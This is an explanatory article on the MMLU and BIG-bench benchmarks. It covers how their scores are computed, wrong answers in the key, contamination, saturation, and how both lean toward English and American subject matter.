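# MMLU and BIG-bench as tests of general ability, and their bias toward English

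## How a general benchmark for language models works

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020) and BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, 2022) are two large collections of test questions for language models. For years, AI developers and researchers quoted scores on them as a measure of a model's general ability. Both collections are almost entirely in English, and many MMLU questions assume knowledge of the United States, so it is unclear what these scores indicate about a model's ability in languages such as Hindi or Yoruba.

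A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence. By repeatedly adding the predicted word and predicting again, it produces whole sentences, and so can answer questions, summarise or translate. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

### One number for many abilities

Until the late 2010s, most language programs did a single task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable or detecting paraphrases, and they tended to fail on text unlike their training examples. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test meant to favour systems that could apply what they had learned from one task to others. It combined nine English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. A public website ranked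 systems by their average score across the nine tasks.

Models quickly caught up with humans on GLUE. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put human performance at 87.1 points, using crowd workers who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The top model score rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019 and 88.4 by early July, passing the human score.

By then Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues had released a successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), with eight tasks chosen to be harder. The human estimate was 89.8 and the best starting score was 71.5, and they expected the gap to be difficult to close. Five months later, Raffel and colleagues nearly closed it, reporting 88.9 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). *DeBERTa* (2020) records the first single model to pass the human estimate, with 89.9 on 29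 December 2020. Models took slightly more than a year to beat GLUE, and after a year they had only drawn level with the human estimate on SuperGLUE, so the usual summary that models beat each test within a year is slightly exaggerated.

"Human level" was also a lower standard than it sounds, since many of the humans were crowd workers with a few minutes' training. Raffel and colleagues noticed that their model beat people by a wide margin on two reading-comprehension tasks, and suspected that those tasks' scoring rules favoured machine-made answers.

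Wang and colleagues described SuperGLUE as a measure of progress toward "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English", and picked tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve. The qualifier "for English" later got lost. Raji, Bender and colleagues point out in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that researchers came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as a general marker of progress for the whole field.

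*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, argued that if models could score near human level on earlier tests while remaining far below people in overall language understanding, the tests must be leaving out something important. MMLU therefore covered a much broader range of subjects, but it was still in English and still reported a single headline score.

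### Scoring a multiple-choice question

The procedure that Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, is still the easiest one to follow.

1. The evaluator assembles a prompt, which is the text that goes into the model. It opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about a named subject.
2. Up to five solved examples come next, each with its options and the correct letter. One of the mathematics examples concerns how many numbers there are in the list from 25 to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the letter B after it.
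3. The test question follows, with its four options and then the word "Answer:" with nothing after it.
4. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The evaluator looks only at the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable of the four as the model's answer.
5. If that letter matches the key, the question counts as correct. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

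Step 2 is few-shot prompting, which means showing the model a few solved examples in the prompt before the test question, without further training. The examples help largely by making the expected format clear. GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU with no examples (the zero-shot setting) and 43.9% with five.

Step 4 can give a model credit for an answer it might not have written on its own. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 12%, A 7%, and C and D 3% each. B counts as the model's answer and earns the point if it is correct, even though three quarters of the probability is on words other than the four letters. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, gives the example of a model whose most likely next word was "Zygote".

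Evaluators can instead let the model write its answer and then extract the letter. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, chose this method for HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, because many commercial models are available only through interfaces that do not disclose token probabilities. But Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, so they had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. Evaluators can also compare the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters.

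These look like clerical details, but Hugging Face ran all three methods on the same questions, each with its own slightly different prompt wording, and they moved scores a great deal:

| Model | Most probable letter | Written letter | Most probable full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA leads by about seven points in the first two columns and trails by four in the last. The maintainers of the code used for the last column later changed it to match the original method, but smaller discrepancies remained. When Mai and Liang reran MMLU with uniform prompts, their results differed from developers' published scores by up to 5 points; GPT-4's score fell from 86.4% to 82.4%. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the options, or changing how an answer is selected,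 could shift a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

A gap of three or four points between an English score from one paper and a Hindi score from another may have nothing to do with the difference in language.

### Correcting for chance

Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25% on average, and this is the chance level. A raw accuracy of 43.9% therefore looks better than it is. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

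corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For GPT-3 on MMLU:

(0.439 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.189 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25

So GPT-3's score was about a quarter of the way from chance level to a perfect score. The resemblance between this fraction and the 25% expected from guessing is a coincidence. A candidate who knew 25% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would get about the same score on average. Real models differ from this candidate because they can often rule out one or two options without being able to identify the right one.

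The same correction has several names. *DataComp-LM* (2024) calls it "centered accuracy". *MuseBench* (2026) calls it "chance-adjusted accuracy" and applies it to each question separately because the number of options varies. *STEER-ME* (2025) presents it as negative marking, in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) points, where n is the number of options. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and the average score over all questions equals the corrected accuracy.

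*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face adopted the correction when it rebuilt its public ranking of models, because random guessing earns a higher score on some of the ranking's tests than on others. A raw score of 52% becomes 4% after correction if every question has two options, and about 47% if every question has ten.

Correcting for guessing matters a good deal for languages in which a model scores poorly. A model might score 70% in English and 40% in another language on four-option questions. These raw scores suggest that it keeps more than half of its ability in the other language. The corrected scores are 60% and 20%, which suggest that it keeps only a third.

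### Averages and margins of error

A test with many subjects needs a rule for combining their scores. A question-weighted average pools all questions, so a subject with more questions counts for more. A subject-weighted average is the mean of the accuracies in each subject, so every subject counts equally. If a model gets 50% on 900 law questions and 90% on 100 algebra questions, its question-weighted average is 54% and its subject-weighted average is 70%.

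A benchmark's overall score can weight every task equally or pool all the questions, and neither method is the correct one. SuperGLUE's creators weighted tasks equally and admitted that they did so for lack of a fair criterion. Hendrycks and colleagues pooled all of MMLU's questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) sensibly reports both figures, next to a chance level of 25.04%, which is not exactly 25% because some questions in its set don't have four options. Multilingual tests also require a choice about how to average over languages, and a mean over fourteen languages can hide a very poor score in one of them.

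Any score also has sampling error, because the questions are a sample of those that could have been asked. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% margin is roughly twice that. The margin is about 1.6 points either way for the 3,842 questions of the medical test, and close to 10 points for 100 questions. A five-point difference between two languages in one small subject is therefore weak evidence that a model is better in one of them. Benchmark papers often omit the margin. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

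### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Some writers use the word when models reach human level, as Hugging Face did when it dropped MMLU from its ranking. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rightly distinguishes the two, since models can all exceed the human average and still differ measurably from one another.

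They also propose an index of saturation. It divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap, giving a ratio R, and then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top five become indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied show high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how the index handles test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On MATH-500, a mathematics test of 500 questions where the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, this gives an index of about 0.92, while using all 500 questions would give about 0.14. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is much less sensitive to such changes than the count is.

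In the raw figures, multilingual benchmarks stay useful for longer than English-only ones. But the multilingual benchmarks in the sample were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that age explains most of the difference. A saturated English test is weak evidence of how models perform in other languages, since two models can tie at the top in English and perform very differently in Yoruba.

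### What a score measures, and in which language

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as conscientiousness directly and have to infer it from a questionnaire. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for applying it to language models because users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented some evidence of validity, though this could be as little as a suggestion that the benchmark's design better captured what users want.

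Benchmarks often lose validity by accidentally testing a second ability. A physics question in Yoruba requires knowing both physics and Yoruba, so a wrong answer could mean the model lacks either one. A question on American contract law translated into Hindi tests both Hindi and knowledge of American law. Tests in English have the same problem, but it is easy to overlook because models handle English best.

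The reason is largely the training text. English often makes up more than 85 to 90% of it, according to figures that Akhtar and colleagues cite. Researchers therefore classify languages as high-, mid- or low-resource by how much digital text is available for training models. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's category. Yoruba, for example, has tens of millions of speakers but is low-resource. The boundaries between categories are conventions that vary between studies.

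Researchers use two main kinds of test to measure how well a model does in another language. A translated benchmark starts with English questions, which people or machines then translate. Because the questions match one for one, a researcher can compare the model's Hindi score directly with its English score. But the questions still cover the subjects the English authors chose, and the translation may introduce errors or translationese, which is wording that sounds translated and can distort a question.

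A native benchmark uses material originally written in the language under test, such as a national school-leaving examination. The wording is natural, and the content is what people who use the language study. However, its scores can't be compared directly with those from a benchmark in another language. If a model gets 60% on a Hindi examination and 75% on MMLU, the Hindi examination may have been harder.

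## MMLU: 57 school and professional subjects in multiple choice

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary arithmetic to professional law. Earlier tests of common sense covered things that almost every child can do, but Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test subjects that people have to study. They used multiple choice because researchers had no standard way to grade free writing.

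### Where the questions came from

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Much of the material was practice questions for American exams, including the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which applicants to graduate school take, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The High School Psychology questions are like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit, and the Professional Law questions are like those in the bar exam, which aspiring American lawyers take. Other questions came from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

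One question from High School Macroeconomics, slightly reworded here, shows the format.

Which of these does US gross domestic product (GDP) leave out?

- A. The US military sets up a base abroad and staffs it with 1,000 Americans.
- B. Shoppers in Japan buy thousands of American-made CDs.
- C. A pop singer from the United States sells out a concert in Paris.
- D. A theatre production from France goes on tour across the United States.

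The answer is C, because GDP counts what people produce inside a country, whatever their nationality. The question is about the United States, but a student of economics anywhere could answer it. Other questions require knowledge specific to the United States. One in Professional Accounting asks how much of a taxpayer's bill is subject to the federal penalty for underpaying estimated tax, and an accountant in Nairobi would have no reason to know that rule.

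Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three sets. The development set has five questions per subject, which serve as the solved examples in few-shot prompts. Researchers can use the 1,540 validation questions to choose settings, and they compute the final score on the test set. According to the paper, the test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. The three sets add up to 15,904 questions rather than 15,908, and the released test set is slightly smaller than the paper's figure, with 14,042 questions according to EvalScope's *MMLU*, the documentation page of an evaluation tool. These differences are too small to matter for any score.

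The released files also contain an auxiliary training set of 99,842 questions, according to TensorFlow's catalogue page for the data, *hendrycks_test*. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure what a model had already learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it reads general text, so models should not need practice questions.

### How much each subject counts

The 57 subjects fall into four groups: the humanities, the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and "Other", which takes in medicine, business and anything that did not fit elsewhere. These are the counts in the released test set:

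| Group | Total | Questions in each subject |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 4,705 | Professional Law 1,534; Moral Scenarios 895; Moral Disputes 346; Prehistory 324; Philosophy 311; High School World History 237; High School US History 204; World Religions 171; High School European History 165; Logical Fallacies 163; Formal Logic 126; International Law 121; Jurisprudence 108 |
| STEM | 3,153 | Elementary Mathematics 378; High School Biology 310; High School Mathematics 270; Conceptual Physics 235; High School Statistics 216; High School Chemistry 203; Astronomy 152; High School Physics 151; Electrical Engineering 145; College Biology 144; Anatomy 135; Machine Learning 112; College Physics 102; Abstract Algebra, College Chemistry, College Computer Science, College Mathematics, Computer Security and High School Computer Science 100 each |
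| Other | 3,107 | Miscellaneous 783; Nutrition 306; Professional Accounting 282; Professional Medicine 272; Clinical Knowledge 265; Marketing 234; Human Aging 223; College Medicine 173; Virology 166; Management 103; Business Ethics, Global Facts and Medical Genetics 100 each |
| Social sciences | 3,077 | Professional Psychology 612; High School Psychology 545; High School Macroeconomics 390; Security Studies 245; High School Microeconomics 238; Sociology 201; High School Geography 198; High School Government and Politics 193; Human Sexuality 131; Econometrics 114; Public Relations 110; US Foreign Policy 100 |

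Professional Law makes up 10.9% of the test's questions. If every subject counted equally, its share would be 1.8%. It has 1,534 questions, one fewer than the fifteen smallest subjects combined.

The usual MMLU score pools all the questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. If a model gets 60% in Professional Law and 90% in every other subject, its question-weighted average is 86.7% and its subject-weighted average is 89.5%. That difference of nearly three points is large, because by 2024 the leading models were within a point or two of one another on MMLU.

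The group scores have the same problem. Professional Law, which tests American law, and Moral Scenarios make up 52% of the humanities questions, so they affect a model's humanities score more than the other eleven subjects combined. Moral Scenarios also has an unusual format. Each question presents two short first-person stories, and the model has to choose the right combination of "wrong" and "not wrong" for the pair.

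### The first results

In 2020 most models did no better than guessing.

| Who or what answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three smaller versions of GPT-3 | 24.9% to 26.0% |
| Crowd workers without special training | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

UnifiedQA had 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. UnifiedQA did better because its developers had trained it further on other question-answering datasets. Both models beat the crowd workers, the only people known to have taken MMLU itself for the paper.

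GPT-3's results were uneven. It scored 69% on US Foreign Policy but 26% on College Chemistry, which is chance level. Each of these subjects had only 100 questions, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error. Nine of its ten worst subjects were STEM subjects that rely heavily on mathematics or calculation. It also did better on College Medicine (47.4%) than on Elementary Mathematics (29.9%), although students learn elementary mathematics long before medicine. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures. For example, it could spell out the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic but got (1 + 1) × 2 wrong.

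GPT-3 was also poorly calibrated. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt, and by as much as 14 points with examples. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, but they contain 46, in 23 pairs.

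Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure whether larger models would solve the test. They had trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to specialize in Professional Law using about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8%. Further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised its score only to 36.1%. But general-purpose models improved quickly, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the whole test in March 2023.

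### The estimate for experts

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% that developers and journalists have often treated as a human expert's score on MMLU. No expert or group of experts obtained it. The estimate is based on results from the exams behind the questions. For each exam, they looked for the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile. For the US medical licensing exam this was around 87%, which they used for Professional Medicine. Where they could find no such figure, they made "an educated guess", and then they averaged across the test.

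The result is uncertain for several reasons. The paper does not report how many subjects rely on guesses, and it gives no margin of error for the estimate. The percentiles describe people who took the real exams, whereas MMLU consists largely of free practice questions, which may be easier or harder. The figure also describes an imaginary panel with a different strong candidate for each subject, such as one person at the 95th percentile in law and another at the 95th percentile in virology. Any single person would almost certainly score far lower.

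A model that scores above 89.8% has therefore beaten a demanding but partly invented standard. One can reasonably conclude that it knows a broader range of exam material than any individual. The claim that it "outperforms human experts" needs more evidence, because practising lawyers and doctors do much more than choose among four options.

### What its creators said it measures

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MMLU measures "real-world text understanding" and assesses the breadth and depth of a model's academic and professional understanding. They expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost" because a model would need extensive world knowledge and expert-level problem solving to do well.

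"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" acknowledges that the test leaves out images, sound and physical interaction, and proposes that future benchmarks cover them. But its main text never discusses languages other than English. It describes the subjects as ones that people learn, without specifying which people or in which language.

The omission is more serious because Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that a model can acquire the knowledge it needs by reading vast amounts of text from the Internet. They worried that even in English there might be too little text on esoteric subjects, because people write far less about them than about everyday life. The shortage must be much worse in a low-resource language such as Yoruba. A high score shows that a model can use its knowledge to answer questions in English, but the 2020 paper offers no evidence about any other language.

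### Wrong answers in the answer key

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and traced them to their original sources where they could. They first asked whether each question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether MMLU's key gave that option. The resulting dataset is called MMLU-Redux.

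Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they checked. That figure gives small subjects the same weight as large ones. For MMLU as a whole, they estimated an error rate of 6.49%.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sampled questions. A third of the sample had the wrong answer in the key. For one question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of these errors probably arose when someone converted the source material into MMLU's format. In College Chemistry, questions that ran over several lines were split, so the end of the question became option A and the original option D disappeared. An Econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which it does not include. In one Formal Logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although they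 mean the same thing.

Experts can disagree about whether a question is faulty, so three annotators independently checked five of the subjects with many errors. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.64 in Human Sexuality to 1.0 in Formal Logic. This is high enough to trust the overall results, but not every individual judgment.

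These errors limit how high a model can score on MMLU. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score 93.5%. The practical maximum is probably a point or two higher, since even a perfect model would sometimes match the key on a faulty question. If two options are correct, for example, it has an even chance of picking the one in the key. Once models score above 90%, much of the remaining gap to 100% is noise.

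Gema and colleagues also argued that the errors distort rankings, but the changes in rank they reported are much less reliable than their error rates. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first when they counted only the sound questions. However, the first ranking covered more than 50 models and the second only ten. Only 43 sound Virology questions were left, so each was worth 2.3 percentage points, and the ten models' scores ranged from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions. The strangest result is GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% in Human Sexuality. Removing faulty questions could cause such a drop only if more than four fifths of the questions were faulty, so the two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the evaluators extracted the answers.

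### Have models seen the questions before?

A benchmark is contaminated when its test questions get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. MMLU is an obvious candidate for contamination, since its questions came from the open web and were then republished there with their answers.

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised MMLU's questions. If it had, the questions' wording should have been unusually predictable to the model in the subjects where it scored best. Instead, it tended to score lower in subjects with more predictable wording (the correlation was −0.43 without solved examples and −0.56 with them), and they concluded that it had not memorised the exact questions. They also noted that most of the questions came from documents or websites that kept questions and answers on separate pages. This was reasonable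 evidence about GPT-3, but it does not apply to models trained after MMLU's release.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found one MMLU test question, almost word for word and with its answer, in the training data of Meta's Llama models. Gema and colleagues noticed that on Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggested memorisation as the reason. Another possible explanation for the law results is that many of the questions don't say which country's law applies, so a model that assumes American law will often match the key without having seen the question.

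Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them online with the correct answer, which shows how easily a question could enter training data. Their other findings are weaker. Six models lost an average of seven points when the questions referred to their subjects indirectly, but the test set-up was probably faulty, since GPT-4o scored only 58.8% on the original wording, against more than 87% on MMLU in ordinary evaluations, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2%. They also report that contamination added about four points to scores, but they calculated this gain by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed 0.4 instead of measuring it.

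The best evidence is from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which examined four base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the first question in Abstract Algebra and then wrote out the next three in order, with their options and correct answers, although none of them was in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including every option and the answer. They ignored differences in spacing and capitalization.

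By this strict rule, 6.9% of MMLU, or roughly 970 questions, had leaked into ERNIE's training. The figure was 0.5% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and below 0.1% for the models from DeepSeek and Tencent. These are minimum figures, because a model can memorize a question without reciting it. The known leaks could have raised ERNIE's MMLU score by at most 6.9 points, and only if it would otherwise have got every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's leaked share was much higher for OpenBookQA, a science quiz, at 85.4%.

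Contamination therefore varies greatly between developers, so a single correction for all models would be a mistake. Contamination could also distort comparisons between languages. If a model has memorised some questions in English but not in Hindi, the gap between its two scores will partly reflect memorisation.

One way to avoid contamination is to write new questions. *MMLU-CF* (2024) is a rebuilt version of MMLU with 10,000 test questions and another 10,000 for validation. The plan is to watch for a growing gap between scores on the two sets as a sign of leakage. Scores on it fell well below the 88.0% the paper cites for MMLU. Some of that drop may come from harder questions, so it doesn't directly measure contamination.

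### MMLU-Pro

By early 2024, MMLU scores barely distinguished the leading models. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus all scored about 86 or 87%. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the small number of answer options, the emphasis on recall over reasoning, and the faulty questions, and built a harder version in five steps.

1. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 broader fields.
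2. They had eight small models answer MMLU, and threw out the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right.
3. They added harder problems, mostly in science and mathematics, from a website of worked problems and two existing datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench.
4. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, bringing most questions from four options to ten.
5. Experts checked the answers and removed unsuitable questions. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then looked for "wrong" options that might in fact be right, and the experts made the final decision.

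In the last check, reviewers found 1,953 options marked wrong in the questions taken from MMLU that were correct or could pass as correct. They also found 350 answers marked correct that were wrong, and 385 unusable questions. The finished test has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options, so random guessing scores a little over 10%.

GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, against 87.4% on MMLU. Very little of that drop comes from the loss of lucky guesses, since the scores corrected for chance are about 69% and 83%, still around 14 points apart. MMLU-Pro also separated models better. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by nine points on it, compared with about one point on MMLU. Across 24 different prompts, MMLU-Pro scores varied by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 points on MMLU. Writing out its reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points, but brought models little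 or no benefit on MMLU.

MMLU-Pro is a clear improvement as a test of reasoning in English, but Gema and colleagues point out that it retains some of MMLU's errors. Much of its content also comes from MMLU, including American law.

### MMLU at the end of 2026

Scores on the original test kept rising after the start of 2024. OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8% late that year, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), passing the estimate for experts and coming within a few points of the highest score that the faulty questions allow. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes MMLU as the dominant general benchmark through 2023, and as saturated once leading models consistently exceeded 90%.

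Leading developers have since largely stopped publishing English MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) gathered published results in August 2026 and found no MMLU score for any of the four frontier models it surveyed: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. When OpenAI introduced a later model in *GPT-6 Astra*, it led with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Such models would almost certainly score at or near MMLU's ceiling, so their exact scores would add little information.

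Leading developers have moved on from MMLU because it barely separates their models from weaker ones that score far lower on harder tests. Developers outside this group still use it. The Indian company Sarvam AI reports 90.6% on MMLU for Sarvam-105B, close to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, the same model scores 78.7%, while the best score in the survey by Agarwal and Jain is 94.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a still harder collection, it scores 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

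MMLU-Pro also now leaves much less room for improvement than it did in 2024. Sarvam-105B scores 81.7% on it, and Claude Opus 5 scores 91.6%.

MMLU's questions are still used in translation. A system card from Anthropic (the technical report that accompanies a new model) includes a section on MMMLU, a version of the test that human translators produced in 14 languages for OpenAI. Questions that no longer separate the best models in English are therefore still used to measure how well models work in other languages, and the translations keep the American subject matter and any uncorrected errors.

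## BIG-bench: 204 contributed tasks and the English subsets drawn from them

MMLU has one question format, but BIG-bench has many, because its organisers asked other researchers to invent the tasks. Srivastava and colleagues released the collection in June 2022 with the paper *Beyond the Imitation Game*. It has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *BIG-bench*, a page about the data by the technology company AIOZ Network. The paper's title refers to the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person in a written conversation.

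### What the contributors wrote

Contributors submitted their tasks through GitHub. Reviewers assessed each submission in two rounds, and contributors had to explain where their data came from, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BIG-bench*. Synced (2022) reported that tasks should be new, cover a diverse range of topics and languages, and be too hard for current models to solve fully. So BIG-bench's organisers, unlike MMLU's creators, planned for languages other than English.

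The topics include linguistics, child development, mathematics, biology, physics, social bias and software development. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- In Emoji Movie, the model sees a few emojis and picks the matching film from a list of five. A boy, a pair of glasses and a lightning bolt stand for *Harry Potter*.
- In Boolean Expressions, the model works out whether a logical formula is true or false. For "not ((not not True))", the answer is False.
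- Another task requires classifying a sentence as causal, correlative or neither. "Drinking this tea calms my nerves" is causal, while "Each time I drink that liquid, I feel queasy" is only correlative.

Most tasks (167) are files that list questions and accepted answers. The others are small programs that question the model and score its replies. For some tasks the organisers also have scores from human raters who did the tasks, whereas MMLU's 89.8% for experts is an estimate that rests partly on guesses. But models are usually compared with the average rater, which is not a high standard for a task that requires special knowledge.

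Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, by having it choose answers from a list rather than write its own. They scored the full text of each option by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities Gopher assigned to its tokens, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

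One of their questions gives the start of a line from a Hindu chant, the Pavamana Mantra, and four possible endings. Gopher gave the right ending, "jyotirgamaya", a total log-probability of −0.8, or a probability of about 45%. The next best option had −2.5, or about 8%. Every extra token makes the total more negative, so this method tends to favour short options.

The tasks Gopher was tested on have from two to thirty-four answer options, so chance level varies widely and a raw average over them is hard to interpret.

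Many tasks are also small. Gopher's reported scores on one of them, Novel Concepts, are all multiples of 4.55%, which fits a set of 22 questions. The smallest model in the family scored 4.55%, apparently one right answer, and Gopher scored 59.1%, apparently thirteen right answers. With so few questions, the margin of error on Gopher's score is about 21 percentage points either way.

### A thousand languages, mostly in one task

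Hugging Face describes BIG-bench as "predominantly English", with tasks in over 1,000 written languages and some in programming or invented languages. The language count is accurate but misleading, because nearly all of those languages come from a single task, Language Identification, in which the model has to name the language of a text. A model may be able to do this without understanding the text, just as a person can recognise written Thai from its letters without being able to read it.

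The dataset card lists five tasks as aimed at low-resource languages:

| Task | Languages |
|---|---|
| Language Identification | 1,000 languages |
| Which Wiki Edit | Twelve, among them English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and Tagalog |
| Conlang Translation Problems | English, German, Finnish, Abma, Apinayé, Inapuri, Ndebele, Palauan |
| Kannada Riddles | Kannada |
| Swahili English Proverbs | Swahili |

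That is 2.5% of the 204 tasks, and most of the languages in Which Wiki Edit are not low-resource. BIG-bench also has tasks in better-resourced languages, including multiple-choice questions in Persian and tasks that pair English proverbs with Russian ones and Swedish proverbs with German ones. The download page, Hugging Face's *bigbench*, lists English as the only language, so anyone choosing a dataset by its labels would miss the tasks in other languages.

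Even the full collection is a poor tool for comparing a model's performance across languages, because contributors wrote different tasks for different languages, and these may differ in difficulty. Only a few tasks have matching versions in more than one language. For example, Entailed Polarity, which tests whether a model can work out what a sentence implies, has a Hindi counterpart.

### How Gopher's developers chose 62 tasks

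Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on BIG-bench before the benchmark's official release, when it had just over 160 tasks. They considered only multiple-choice tasks stored as question files, and removed every task tagged with any of nine keywords. Four of the keywords concern language: "translation", "low-resource language", "non-English" and "multilingual". The other five cover things like example tasks, programs and tests of how a model handles long texts.

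They also removed four tasks by hand. Two were the Hindi version of Entailed Polarity and the Persian multiple-choice questions. The third was about suicide risk, which they did not consider an appropriate use of language models. They removed the fourth, Dyck Languages, for not being in English, although it consists of sequences of brackets that the model has to close in the right order.

All 62 remaining tasks are in English. Rae and colleagues don't report how many tasks they dropped because of language and how many because of format, so it is unknown how much the language filter reduced the collection. They kept the English version of Entailed Polarity but dropped the Hindi version, which removed one of the few direct comparisons between two languages in BIG-bench.

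The filter was sensible because Gopher's developers had trained the model almost entirely on English text and wanted to know what it could do with that training. They also stated the restriction openly, but a short summary can easily omit it. Gopher averaged 54.0% on the 62 tasks with five solved examples, and someone who reads only that it "scored 54% on BIG-bench" will not know that Kannada, Swahili, Hindi and Persian were left out.

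MMLU and BIG-bench also supplied 78% of the tasks in Gopher's evaluation. Rae and colleagues described the evaluation as covering "152 diverse tasks", of which 57 were MMLU subjects and 62 came from BIG-bench.

### Knowing about a culture without knowing its language

The line from the Pavamana Mantra comes from a BIG-bench task called Hindu Knowledge, on which Gopher did remarkably well. The table compares Gopher with the next largest model in its family, which has 7.1 billion parameters. Each model was given five solved examples.

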